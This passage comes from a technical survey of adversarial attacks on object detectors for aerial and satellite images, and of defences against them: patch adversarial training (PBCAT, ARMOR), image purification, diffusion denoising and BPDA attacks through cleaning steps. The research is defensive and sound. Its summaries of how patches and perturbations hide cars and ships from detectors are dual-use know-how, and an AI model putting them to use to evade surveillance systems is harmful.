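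The deformation made the attack weaker on crowded objects. Under attack, YOLOv4's AP rose from 0.28% to 2.19% for vehicles and from 0.25% to 1.62% for storage tanks. Dai attributes this to stretched boxes that overlap a neighbouring object of the same class and count as correct detections. Checking each class separately is therefore important when using such an attack to train a detector for car parks or harbours.

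Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images*, try to move boxes away from their original positions. Their "patches" are faint changes of up to 10/255 in selected parts of each object, unlike the strongly coloured patterns that an attacker could print. To choose these parts, they divide the object into cells, cover each cell in turn and select the cells that change the prediction most when covered.

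The box-drifting loss measures the highest IoU between each original box and any current prediction. The attack lowers this value, and the loss stops contributing once the boxes no longer overlap. An older loss rewards expanding every box to cover the whole image, which a small patch can't achieve. Its gradient therefore stays large and can overwhelm the gradient of the class loss. The table gives mAP on 2,000 DIOR images for detectors with ResNet-50 backbones.

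| Detector | Clean | Class loss only | Class and older box loss | Class and box-drifting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 88.3 | 55.2 | 50.9 | 47.8 |
| FCOS | 87.3 | 55.8 | 52.6 | 47.0 |
| RetinaNet | 87.3 | 42.9 | 42.6 | 39.6 |

The class loss causes most of the drop in detection scores, and the box-drifting loss lowers them by a further 3 to 9 points. These results are easier to interpret than LGP's because all three losses use the same budget and alter the same share of pixels, 5.9%. On 2,000 DOTA images, the full attack reduced Faster R-CNN's score from 68.7 to 26.6 while changing only about 3% of the pixels.

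Sun and colleagues' loss could reach the angle if an attacker applied it to oriented boxes, since turning a ship's box is one way to lower its IoU. The obstacle is that the exact IoU of rotated boxes is hard to differentiate, as Wang and colleagues explain. A Gaussian loss would be a convenient substitute. For now, the four attacks cover the following outputs:

| Attack | Boxes | Class | Position | Width and height | Angle |
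|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGP | upright and oriented | yes | yes | yes | at most indirectly |
| Foreground Feature Approximation | oriented | yes | centre only | no | no |
| Adaptive deformation | upright | yes | yes | yes | none to attack |
| Box drifting | upright | yes | yes | through IoU | none to attack |

### What an angle term would add to adversarial training

None of these four attack papers tests a defended detector. The closest work on robust training, by Ci and colleagues, has no separate angle term. The pretraining method in *Structured Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Images* could in principle provide the backbone for an oriented detector, but it leaves open how to train the angle output.

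If the loss regresses the angle directly, the jump at the boundary can mislead the attacker's search in adversarial training. For the 3-by-1 box at 89°, a prediction of −90° is almost correct, but its loss is more than twice that of a prediction at a right angle to the object. The search could therefore use up its budget on changes that barely move the box, and the detector would learn little from training on those images.

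A Gaussian loss removes this false target but gives more weight to long objects. For the same 15-degree error, a ship contributes 22 times as much KL divergence as a car, so in a harbour the attack might concentrate on ships and have little effect on parked cars. In practice, detectors compress the divergence before using it as a loss, which reduces the imbalance. Limiting each object's contribution, as CWAT does, would reduce it further. The Gaussian loss does not change with the heading of a square box, so training on it would not protect the heading of an aircraft with such a box.

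Adding the angle to the attack loss may change overall AP50 very little, since the choice of loss made little difference in the re-test on photographs. Any benefit is more likely to appear for long ships, lorries and bridges, and at an IoU threshold of 0.75. Averages over all classes at a threshold of 0.5 could hide it.

Some detectors predict a box's angle by classifying it into intervals. Choosing the most likely interval blocks the gradient, so an attack on the final box may fail even if the detector is easy to fool. Testers should attack the interval scores instead.

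### Whether rotation-equivariant features help

A network is rotation-equivariant if turning the image turns its features in a predictable way. It doesn't have to learn every heading of a ship separately, which could make adversarial training work better on small datasets. *Fourier Angle Alignment for Oriented Object Detection in Remote Sensing* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to align features with an object's direction. It also describes a conflict between tasks in the detection head. One likely source of such conflict is that a ship's predicted class should stay the same when the ship turns, while its predicted angle has to change.

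Equivariance can make a detector equally robust or equally weak at every heading, but it does not in itself limit the damage an attacker can do. If a perturbation hides a ship heading north from a perfectly equivariant detector, turning both the ship and the perturbation by 90 degrees will hide the ship heading east.

ReDet, the rotation-equivariant detector in the attack experiments, fits this reasoning. Under white-box attack with Foreground Feature Approximation, it kept 19.6 points, between two detectors not designed to be equivariant, RoI Transformer (18.0) and Gliding Vertex (21.6). ReDet did better than the other six detectors against transfer attacks, but attacks computed on it transferred worst. This suggests that its features differ from those of an ordinary ResNet-50, and that the difference protects it only until an attacker gains access to a similar model.

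Researchers could first test the role of the angle without training a new detector. They could rotate each tile in steps of 15 degrees, then attack only the angle output of an ordinary oriented detector, with the same perturbation limit for every image. If the errors cluster around one heading, the angle boundary is a likely cause. If they depend mainly on how long and thin the objects are, changing how the detector represents angles would probably do little to make it more robust.

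## Training against adversarial patches

Whole-image adversarial training prepares a detector for faint changes to every pixel, but a printed patch can completely change a small number of them. On a tile of 256 by 256 pixels, a budget of 8/255 lets each pixel change by 8 brightness levels per colour channel, a total of about 524,000. If a 14 by 10 pixel patch on a car's roof shifts each of its pixels by 200 levels, the total is only 28,000, but all of it falls on that car. Training against patches therefore requires examples that contain patches. In the best-documented attempt on overhead images, the researchers gave up optimising the patches and used random ones.

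### A large change in a small area

*PBCAT*, which trains detectors on everyday photographs, states the aim as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta \odot M\|_\infty \le \beta} L_d\big(f_\theta(x+\delta\odot M),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here f_θ is the detector, L_d is its loss, and δ is the change to the image. The mask M is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying by it (⊙) confines the change to the patch. The limit β is much larger than the ε used in whole-image training.

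The trainer also has to choose M, because a real patch may be off-centre, rotated or an unexpected size. When Du and colleagues computed their roof patches, they rotated them by up to 20 degrees either way and varied the contrast by up to 20%, to allow for errors in placement and printing. A detector that trains on patches in one fixed position may resist them only in that position. If the patch is always in the middle of the box, the detector may also learn to locate the box by finding the patch.

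Searching for the most damaging patch position takes a lot of computation. One method designed for classifiers tries t positions at each of k steps, which requires k(1 + t) passes through the network for each object, according to *PBCAT*. With ten steps and four positions, a tile with 50 cars would need 2,500 passes for a single update of the detector.

Computing a stock of patches in advance avoids having to generate them during training, but it doesn't protect against newly optimised patches. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) trained YOLOv5 on COCO photographs, half of them with patches from a stock of 50. The detector missed 62.1% of the objects with these patches before training and 16.2% afterwards. It missed 58.8% when the team computed new patches against the trained detector. Its miss rate for patches of random noise fell from 52.5% to 17.8%, so it had learned to handle partly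 covered objects but not newly optimised patterns.

These figures can be compared only with one another. The trained detector's mAP was higher on images with familiar patches (0.755) than on clean ones (0.468), which suggests that the two tests used different images or labels.

The trainer therefore has to renew the patches as the detector changes. Lee and colleagues needed 49 hours to optimise one patch in the usual way, and still needed 4.5 hours with their faster method.

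### PBCAT step by step

*PBCAT* makes short-lived patches for the current batch of images. Each pass works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the batch with the current changes. One backward pass gives the gradients for the detector's parameters and for the pixels.
2. Update the parameters.
3. Move the patch values by 8/255 and a faint whole-image perturbation by 4/255, in the direction that raises the loss. Clip the patch to 64/255 and the perturbation to 4/255.
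4. Give each object a 50% chance of receiving a patch. The patch is a square at a random position near the centre of the box, and its side is about 28% of the box's diagonal.
5. Divide each square into 64 cells and keep the 32 with the largest average gradient.
6. Paste the patches, add the whole-image perturbation and run the same batch again, for eight passes in all.

The method reuses batches through the FreeAT procedure, as Li and colleagues did for whole-image training, and the detector starts from the same robust ResNet-50 backbone. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 34 hours for the whole-image method. The training patches alter pixels less than printed patches, which can change a pixel by far more than 64 levels.

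The team trained on COCO's 118,287 photographs, then tested how well each detector found people under three attacks. AdvPatch puts a square patch on the person, AdvTexture covers the clothing with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT covers it with a pattern that resembles camouflage. The AdvPatch test uses real photographs, and the clothing tests use a rendered person in front of photographed scenes. The attacker had full knowledge of each detector. The table gives AP50 for Faster R-CNN.

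| Training | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | Clean rendered scenes | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Whole-image, MTD | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| Whole-image, robust backbone | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT scored 17 to 30 points higher under attack than the better of the two whole-image methods and lost less than a point on clean photographs. The results on clothing are especially encouraging because no training example had a strong pattern over a whole person.

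These gains depended on adding a faint whole-image perturbation and choosing cells by their gradient. A detector trained only on square patches scored 35.4 under AdvPatch, slightly less than the standard detector, and below 2 on both clothing attacks. Adding the perturbation raised the AdvPatch score to 72.8. Choosing cells by their gradient added only 5 more points on AdvPatch but raised AdvTexture from 24.9 to 63.3. The main results list an AdvTexture score of 60.2 for what should be the same model, so differences of a few points deserve little weight.

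Larger patches made training less effective. In a version with 16 cells per square, doubling the square's side length lowered the AdvPatch score from 78.3 to 63.4, perhaps because the larger patch hid too much of the person.

The benefit also depended on the detector. Under AdvPatch, PBCAT raised DN-DETR from 2.4 to 56.3 but FCOS only from 53.9 to 58.0. The evidence from real clothing consists of four videos, in which the trained Faster R-CNN found the person in most frames.

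Some of these settings would not suit overhead images. For a ship of 100 by 10 pixels, the rule for patch size gives a square 28 pixels wide, nearly three times the width of the ship. For a car of 15 by 6 pixels in a satellite image, it gives a square less than 5 pixels wide, too small to divide into 64 cells. Each pixel could be treated as a cell, but this lowered the AdvTexture score from 60.2 to 20.4 in the tests on people. A version for overhead images would need rectangular patches aligned with the object's heading, and some patches on the ground beside it.

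### Patch defences tried on overhead images

Most earlier work on overhead images tries to find or remove the patch. *A Cascade Defense Method for Multidomain Adversarial Attacks under Remote Sensing Detection* locates the patch, fills in the area, and strengthens the detector's feature learning. *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) treats a patch in a drone image as an obstruction to remove and needs no adversarial patches for training.

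Other researchers have trained detectors to recognise patches. *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, from IQT, a US organisation that invests in technology for intelligence agencies, describes a network trained on about 1,330 satellite images with ten known patches pasted at random sizes and positions. The roughly 330 validation images contained the same ten patches, so the test resembles the one of YOLOv5 on familiar patches and does not show how the network would perform on new ones.

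*Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision* (2025) trains a detector called Ad_YOLO+ on a dataset of adversarial patches and tests it on data including VisDrone images. In a flight simulator, Ad_YOLO+ lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks. Its name suggests that it is a successor to AD-YOLO, a defence that detects patches as well as people. In *PBCAT*'s tests, a Faster R-CNN version of AD-YOLO scored 39.0 under an adaptive AdvPatch attack, barely above the standard detector's 37.3.

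Training on more varied patches seems to help. Zheng (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, reports that a more diverse dataset improved existing defences by 15.09% in AP50, although adaptive attacks could still get past many of them.

No one appears to have published scores for an overhead detector trained on patches optimised during training. *ARMOR* tried adversarial fine-tuning on images of a street and found it "highly unstable", with poor results in every test, but doesn't report the scores. It used 780 training images, about 150 times fewer than PBCAT, and a YOLOv3 detector without a robust backbone. Either difference could explain the failure, so the result is weak evidence that training on optimised patches cannot work for overhead images.

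### ARMOR: random patches and black backgrounds

ARMOR is a training method for sites where the defender can label only a few hundred images. It adapts on-manifold adversarial training, which trains a generative model to keep images on the manifold (the small part of all possible pixel combinations that looks like real data), then searches there for adversarial examples. Both steps need far more data than one site provides.

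ARMOR replaces the generative model with the box labels that the defender already has. It starts from a YOLOv3 car detector trained on the COWC dataset and fine-tunes it in three phases:

1. Ordinary fine-tuning on images from the site.
2. Fine-tuning on the same images with everything outside the labelled boxes painted black.
3. Fine-tuning on a mixture of the blackened images and the originals.

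The team made ten copies of each image with simulated weather or changes in light. They also placed a patch of random pixels in the middle of each labelled car and generated new pixels at every epoch.

The last phase corrects a shortcut that the detector can learn from the blackened images. Every area that isn't black in those images contains a car, so the detector can score well by drawing boxes around whatever isn't black. It would then report cars everywhere in ordinary images.

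The random patches take the place of the inner maximisation. In effect, the training problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim U}\left[L_d\big(f_\theta(x_{\delta}),\,y\big)\right]$$

where x_δ is the image with the random pattern δ pasted on the car and U is the uniform distribution of pixel values. The trainer no longer needs gradients for the patch, and the training examples don't depend on the detector's current weaknesses. In ordinary adversarial training, every update changes which patch is worst, and with few images this can prevent the training from settling.

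The disadvantage is that an average can hide the worst case. The roof patch of Du and colleagues has 96,000 adjustable colour values, and random sampling will almost never produce a pattern as harmful as an optimised one. Random patches mainly teach the detector that a car with a covered roof is still a car. The YOLOv5 results suggest that this is useful but not sufficient.

### Results on the street

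The main experiment uses Du and colleagues' 780 training and 63 test frames of the side street. The team pasted patches onto car roofs in the test frames. They computed the transferred patch on the COWC detector before any fine-tuning at the site. They computed the defence-aware patch on the fine-tuned detector, with full knowledge of how it was trained. The main score is the average confidence for the labelled cars, again with a cut-off of 0.5.

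In the table, each cell gives the average confidence, then the AP.

| Fine-tuning at the site | Clean | Transferred patch | Defence-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.89 / 0.98 | 0.18 / 0.39 | 0.11 / 0.27 |
| With weather changes | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 0.99 | 0.14 / 0.95 |
| Weather and random patches | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.52 / 0.92 | 0.25 / 0.92 |
| The same, then black backgrounds | 0.81 / 0.64 | 0.76 / 0.47 | 0.59 / 0.30 |
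| The same, then the mixture only | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.49 / 0.86 |
| All three phases (ARMOR) | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.97 |

ARMOR kept an average confidence of 0.62 under the defence-aware patch, compared with 0.14 for fine-tuning with weather changes, the team's usual baseline. Four defences that clean the image or average over noisy copies of it reached at most 0.30. The baseline's AP under the same patch was still 0.95, because most cars fell below the cut-off but still scored higher than the background.

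The detector may still miss some cars even though the average score is 0.62. The standard deviation is 0.20, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the cars would score below 0.5.

Training with random patches raised the detector's confidence under a defence-aware patch only from 0.14 to 0.25. Adding the phase with black backgrounds raised it to 0.59, a surprisingly large effect given that the attack changes only the roof. The team attributes this to the detector having to rely on features of the car itself. Part of the increase may come from the detector reporting cars too readily, since AP on clean images fell to 0.64 at this stage. This cannot explain the whole increase, because the final phase restored the AP without losing confidence under attack.

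Skipping the phase with only black backgrounds gave slightly higher confidence under the transferred patch (0.78, versus 0.73 for the full method) but lower confidence under the defence-aware patch (0.49). The simpler version could suit a defender who expects only transferred patches, although 63 frames are too few to rely on a difference of 0.05.

The team also compared the features inside ARMOR's detector with those of the COWC detector, to see whether the new training had simplified them. The estimated number of independent directions in the features fell from 1.74 to 1.64, with standard deviations above 0.5, which is weak support for the manifold explanation. The comparison also leaves out the plainly fine-tuned detector, so any difference could come from training at the site.

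### Stronger attacks, a drone and printed patches

Some versions of the defence-aware attack were stronger than the one in the main experiment. The team made five changes to the attack, one at a time, and detection confidence ranged from 0.66 to 0.48. The strongest version, at 0.48, started from random pixels instead of the transferred patch. Lowering the average detection score instead of the highest one also helped the attacker, bringing confidence to 0.52. Combining these two changes, which the team did not test, could lower confidence further.

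The 0.48 is a better estimate than the 0.62 of ARMOR's resistance to an informed attacker. It is just below the cut-off, so such an attacker might hide about half of the cars. The other defences all scored lower than 0.48, even under the original, weaker attack.

The next table gives average confidence under other conditions. The baseline is fine-tuning with weather changes.

| Condition | Baseline, clean | ARMOR, clean | Patch | Baseline, attacked | ARMOR, attacked |
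|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone over a car park | 0.94 | 0.90 | transferred | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Drone over a car park | 0.94 | 0.90 | defence-aware | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Street, printed patch | 0.96 | 0.92 | transferred | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Toy cars with motion blur | 0.95 | 0.65 | transferred | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The drone dataset has only 541 images, but the camera moves and the background keeps changing. Under the defence-aware patch, ARMOR and the baseline both did better there than on the street data, but ARMOR's advantage over the baseline shrank from 0.48 to 0.28. The street results alone would therefore overstate how much ARMOR adds.

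For the outdoor test, the team printed a transferred patch and fixed it to a car roof, much as Du and colleagues had done. ARMOR's confidence was 0.75, close to the 0.73 in the digital test. This is evidence that the protection survives printing and daylight, but the printed patch was not computed against ARMOR.

Existing adversarial patterns for the ground around a car had little effect on ARMOR, which scored 0.78, while the other defences scored between 0.21 and 0.66. These patterns were also transferred rather than designed with the defence in mind. The team estimated that defence-aware patterns would take over 600 times as much computation as a roof patch.

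### How far the results apply

The 63 test frames come from the same video as the training frames, so the detector has probably already seen the same street and perhaps many of the same parked cars. Most versions reach an AP of 1.00 on clean frames, so the test is easy without an attack. The reported spreads measure variation between cars, not between training runs. The experiments also use only one class, so they cannot test whether ARMOR would confuse a van with a lorry.

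The motion-blur test gives some idea of performance away from the training site. The team filmed three palm-sized cars with pull-back motors and tested detectors fine-tuned on the street. Without a patch, ARMOR's confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the baseline and 0.92 for the detector not trained at the site. So ARMOR had made the detector worse at finding ordinary cars in a new setting. Under attack, ARMOR still had the highest confidence of the three, at 0.59.

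A defender with a fixed camera over a car park could reasonably accept this trade-off, since the background stays the same and images from the site are available for training. Accepting it would be riskier for a drone that flies to new places, where cars missed for ordinary reasons may be much more common than adversarial patches.

### Removing context from small objects

Cars in street images are close enough for their roofs, windows and bonnets to be visible. A satellite image shows so little of a car that the surrounding road or parking bay becomes an important clue. If a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel tile contains 50 cars of 15 by 6 pixels, ARMOR's second phase would black out 99.6% of it, and the detector would learn to recognise cars from the little detail that remains.

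The motion-blur result suggests that ARMOR could perform worse on coarser images, which lose detail as blurred ones do. Under blur, ARMOR lost much more confidence than the detectors trained with normal backgrounds. The team gives a similar explanation, that blur changes the features ARMOR relies on. But the test also used toy cars in a different scene, so it does not isolate the effect of lost detail.

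Small objects may also make the shortcut in the blackened images harder to unlearn. A black mask has a sharper edge than a blurred car, and that edge coincides exactly with the box the detector has to predict. Upright boxes also leave ground visible around objects that lie at an angle. A car of 4.5 by 1.8 metres parked at 45 degrees fills only 41% of its upright box. Masks based on oriented boxes would remove more of the background, but they would also reveal the object's angle during training.

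Relying less on context could still help a detector resist some attacks. Attacks on oriented detectors became much weaker when researchers prevented them from changing the background, and printed backgrounds hid model aircraft almost completely. A detector that ignores the background might resist both kinds of attack, but ARMOR's experiments include neither.

One compromise would be to leave a strip of real background around each box. At 0.3 metres per pixel, a 10-pixel margin would keep 3 metres of road or parking bay on every side of the car. Training with margins of different widths would show how much context the detector needs to find small cars and how much each extra metre reduces robustness.

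## Cleaning the image before detection

Purification means processing each image before detection to remove whatever an attacker has added. It leaves the detector unchanged, so it suits a defender who has bought a detector and cannot retrain it, and one cleaning step can protect several detectors. However, it also alters images that no one has attacked, which can make small objects harder to detect because they have little detail to begin with.

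### Compression and smoothing

The simplest methods remove fine detail, because adversarial patterns usually contain a lot of it. JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores the finest variations in each block only roughly. Spatial smoothing replaces each pixel with a value typical of its neighbours. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) weakens only areas where brightness changes abruptly.

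*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) tested JPEG compression, smoothing and local gradients smoothing (LGS) on bounding-box detection, using a Faster R-CNN and 1,000 xView images. Without an attack, JPEG compression lowered mAP from 27.2 to 23.3, smoothing to 21.8 and LGS to 19.1. These are losses of 14%, 20% and 30%, compared with 7%, 6% and 13% on COCO photographs. The smaller objects in xView are a likely reason, although the datasets differ in other ways too. The smoothing window was 3 pixels wide, half the width of a car in a typical xView image, so it blended much of the car with the road.

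### Attacks through the cleaning step

An attacker who knows about the cleaning step g can treat it and the detector f as one function, f(g(x)). If g is a neural network, the attacker can compute gradients through both parts. Compression is harder to attack this way because it rounds numbers. If a cleaning step rounds brightness to the nearest 10, for example, raising a pixel from 120 to 122 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

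The usual solution is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real cleaning step forwards but replaces it with a smooth function when computing the gradient. A cleaned image looks much like the original, so the simplest replacement is to assume that g(x) equals x:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big) \approx \nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

In the rounding example, the attacker now learns that a brighter pixel would raise the loss. After a few updates the pixel passes 125, and the cleaning step rounds it to 130. If the cleaning step adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over several draws of the noise.

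Many cleaning defences for classifiers failed against such attacks because they only hid the gradients. Liu and colleagues ran each attack on xView with and without knowledge of the cleaning step. They pasted one square patch at a random position in each image and optimised it for 200 steps. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

| Defence | Clean | 50-pixel patch, cleaning ignored | 50-pixel patch, cleaning attacked | 100-pixel patch, cleaning ignored | 100-pixel patch, cleaning attacked |
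|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| JPEG | 23.3 | 19.3 | 11.2 | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| Smoothing | 21.8 | 16.2 | 11.0 | 12.4 | 6.5 |
| LGS | 19.1 | 11.9 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| Segment and Complete | 27.2 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 23.2 | 22.1 |

Against the smaller patch, JPEG compression scored 10.9 points higher than an undefended detector when the attacker ignored the defense, but only 2.8 points higher when the attacker accounted for it. LGS gave no protection when the attacker accounted for it. The attack on JPEG approximated the compression as g(x) = x, and a closer approximation might lower JPEG's score further.

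Liu and colleagues also adversarially trained the detector on xView. Their attack settings suggest that they trained on optimised patches, so scores exist for an overhead detector trained this way. The detector scored 22.2 on clean images, 12.1 against the smaller patch and 7.2 against the larger one. They trained for only ten epochs because of the computation required, and say that longer training might have helped.

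### Diffusion purification

A learned denoiser is a network that turns an attacked image back into a clean one. Most learn from known attacks and may fail on others. A diffusion model avoids this by learning only from clean images.

Yu, Ghamisi and Xu (2023), in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models*, applied the idea to overhead tiles in a method called UAD-RS:

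1. Train a network on clean tiles to predict the noise in a tile at any of 1,000 noise levels.
2. Add random noise to the incoming tile, up to a chosen level t.
3. Run the network t times, removing a little noise each time.
4. Give the result to the classifier.

The second step computes

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where x is the incoming tile, ε is random noise (here not the perturbation budget), and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t rises. The added noise disrupts the perturbation, and the network rebuilds the tile to resemble the clean ones it has seen. If t is too low, part of the perturbation survives. If it is too high, the content of the tile disappears as well.

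To choose the noise level t, the team purified 100 attacked tiles at each of twelve levels from 10 to 120. They kept the level at which the classifier's features best matched its features for clean tiles. The diffusion model needs no examples of the attack, but choosing t this way does, so the method is less independent of the attack than the paper suggests.

The table gives scene-label accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18, which scored 96.4 on clean tiles from both datasets. The white-box attack is iterative and similar to PGD, and the transfer attack is Xu and Ghamisi's method based on averaged images. TGDN is an earlier learned denoiser. PSGAN combines adversarial training with a perturbation-seeking generative network that cleans the tile.

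| Cleaning | UC Merced, white-box | UC Merced, transfer | AID, white-box | AID, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| PSGAN | 38.8 | 25.9 | 61.3 | 29.6 |
| TGDN | 63.4 | 46.2 | 27.7 | 18.3 |
| UAD-RS | 66.5 | 49.0 | 56.4 | 34.5 |

UAD-RS was the most consistent of the three, but PSGAN did better against the white-box attack on AID. The white-box attacks used the gradients of the classifier alone, and no attack went through the cleaning step, so these scores are probably too high for an attacker who knows about that step. The comparison also omits unattacked tiles that had been through cleaning, so it is unknown how much cleaning affects accuracy on them.

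The diffusion model worked less well on unfamiliar images. When Yu and colleagues trained it on UC Merced and used it on AID, accuracy under the white-box attack fell from 56.4% to 37.4%. A defender would probably need a new model for each sensor or region.

The team also tested networks that label every pixel, which depend more on exact positions than scene classifiers do. On satellite images of Zurich, purification raised one network's accuracy under a strong white-box attack from 33.5% to 64.4%, compared with 75.3% on clean images. In another test, with the transfer attack, purification lowered accuracy from 54.9% to 53.1%. Yu and colleagues warn that very bright pixels, which are common in the Zurich images, can lead to uneven denoising. Metal roofs and ship decks could cause the same problem for a detector, but none of these experiments evaluated bounding boxes.

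Other defences discard suspicious images instead of cleaning them. Yu and colleagues place *Lie to Me*, a soft-threshold defence for overhead images, in this group. Discarding images is risky in surveillance, because an attacker who wants to hide a ship succeeds if the system throws away the tile and no one looks at it.

### How noise affects a 10-pixel car

With the usual settings for a 1,000-step model, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 6 brightness levels at t = 10, 22 at t = 50 and 43 at t = 100, relative to the image. Averaging over n pixels reduces the noise by a factor of √n. An area of n pixels that differs from its surroundings by c brightness levels therefore has a signal-to-noise ratio of

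$$\frac{c\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the noise's standard deviation. Below a ratio of about 3, the area is hard to distinguish from chance variation.

Suppose a car measures 10 by 4 pixels and is 40 levels brighter than the road. Its windscreen covers 6 pixels and is 40 levels darker than the roof. The last column shows the same windscreen at ten times the resolution.

| Noise level t | Whole small car | Its windscreen | Windscreen of the large car |
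|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 | 18 | 176 |
| 50 | 12 | 4.4 | 44 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 23 |

At t = 100, the small car is still visible as a bright shape, but noise almost hides its windscreen. The diffusion model fills in the missing detail from what it learned in training, and could turn the car into a skip or a piece of pavement. It could also move the car's edges, and with a box this small, a shift of 2 pixels can be enough for the detection to count as a miss.

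Adding less noise leaves more of the attack intact. A perturbation of 8 intensity levels across the car's 40 pixels has a signal-to-noise ratio of 9 at t = 10 and 2.3 at t = 50. In this example, noise at around t = 50 hides most of the perturbation on the car without hiding the windscreen. The useful range is narrow, and it would be narrower for a car with less contrast. The large car tolerates far more noise, so one noise level is unlikely to suit images from both a low-flying drone and a satellite.

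The calculation considers only the car. A perturbation spread over thousands of background pixels is much easier to distinguish from the noise, so the purifier has to detect it as unnatural and remove it.

### Finding and covering patches

Noise that hides a change of 8 brightness levels barely affects a patch that changes pixels by 200 levels. According to *DiffPAD* (2024), purification designed for faint perturbations may not work on patches. Most patch defences therefore try to locate the patch, then cover it or fill it in.

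Segment and Complete, the strongest defence in the xView table, uses a small network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. The network first learns from 50,000 attacked images, then from patches optimised to fool it. An attacker may still make it miss part of a patch, so a second step completes the shape. For a square patch with sides of s pixels, this step masks every s-by-s square that differs from the marked area in at most a fraction γ of its pixels. For a 50-pixel patch with γ = 0.2, the network can misjudge up to 500 pixels and the mask will still cover the whole patch.

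Against the 100-pixel patch, the network scored 11.1 after the first stage of training and 15.4 after the second, and shape completion raised the score to 22.1. This is the most convincing test of a cleaning defence on overhead imagery described here, because the attacker had full knowledge of the defence, and Liu and colleagues tried several ways of approximating its thresholds and reported the strongest.

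However, the test favours masking. At 0.3 metres per pixel, a 100-pixel patch is 30 metres wide, and its random position often leaves most objects uncovered. Masking it restores detection of everything else. But masking a patch on a car's roof would hide the whole car, because the smallest square the defence considers on xView is 25 pixels, or 7.5 metres, wide.

*Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection* tries to restore the hidden part of the vehicle instead. The team pasted ordinary textures over vehicles in VisDrone images and trained a small autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to replace the textures with the original pixels. They tested it with seven detectors, using patches that covered 20% of each box.

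Before cleaning, the optimised patches hid 84% of the vehicles that the detectors had found without them, and plain grey patches hid 53%. After cleaning, the optimised patches still hid 59%, slightly more than the uncleaned grey patches. This suggests that the autoencoder removes much of the harmful pattern but restores too little of the vehicle. In the same experiments, a version that only masked the patch was not an adequate defence.

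The attacker knew the detectors but did not optimise patches through the autoencoder. The paper concedes that patterns unlike the training textures would probably escape. The team excluded vehicles covering less than 0.1% of the image, or about 20 by 20 pixels after resizing, so the results do not apply to very small objects.

Other methods look for patches in different ways:

- *PatchZero* (2023) trains a network to find patches, including ones designed to evade it, and paints them over with the average pixel value. Its overhead test uses scene labels, and its box test uses everyday photographs.
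- *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) compares several denoised versions of an image. They differ most where there is a patch, and the same diffusion model then restores that area.
- *PAD* (2024) needs no training. It looks for regions that share little information with their surroundings or respond unusually to compression.
- *AntiStyler* also needs no training, and masks pixels with the random-looking style typical of adversarial patterns.

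### Cleaning defences in the street test

*ARMOR* compares several of these approaches on the images of a side street, using the detector's confidence in each car's box. Without cleaning, the fine-tuned detector's confidence averaged 0.36 under the transferred patch. PAD raised this to 0.48, and SHIELD, a defence based on JPEG compression, raised it to 0.42. Randomized smoothing, which combines predictions from many noisy copies of the image, lowered it to 0.31. All three averages were below the cut-off of 0.5.

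The patch was smooth enough to survive printing, and this smoothness also helped it survive compression. In one example, PAD combined with a segmentation model found and masked only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car with the masked patch. The team suggests that the smooth pattern and distractions such as construction sites made the patches hard to locate. Segment and Complete gave results similar to PAD's against these patches, although it had succeeded on xView, where the patches did not have to be smooth and were similar to those it had trained on.

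Randomized smoothing also had trouble with unoptimised patches. Its confidence was 0.46 when the cars carried random patterns, compared with roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for the other cleaning defences. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, found that noise can strengthen a patch against classifiers of everyday photographs. Patches reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 76.1% to 29.8%, and adding noise reduced it to 3.4%. The patches' success rate rose from 46% to 78%, so the noise probably strengthened them as well as causing errors of its own. Defences that begin by adding noise may therefore make patches more effective, although diffusion purification removes the noise before classification.

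The cleaning defences scored at most 0.30 under the defence-aware patch, and ARMOR scored 0.62. The team optimised ARMOR's patch on ARMOR itself, but optimised the patch for the cleaning defences on the fine-tuned detector without the cleaning step. An attack through that step could lower these defences' scores further, as it did for JPEG on xView. The scores for PAD, SHIELD and smoothing may therefore be too high, and ARMOR's lead is probably not due to an unfair test.

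### Guarantees and running time

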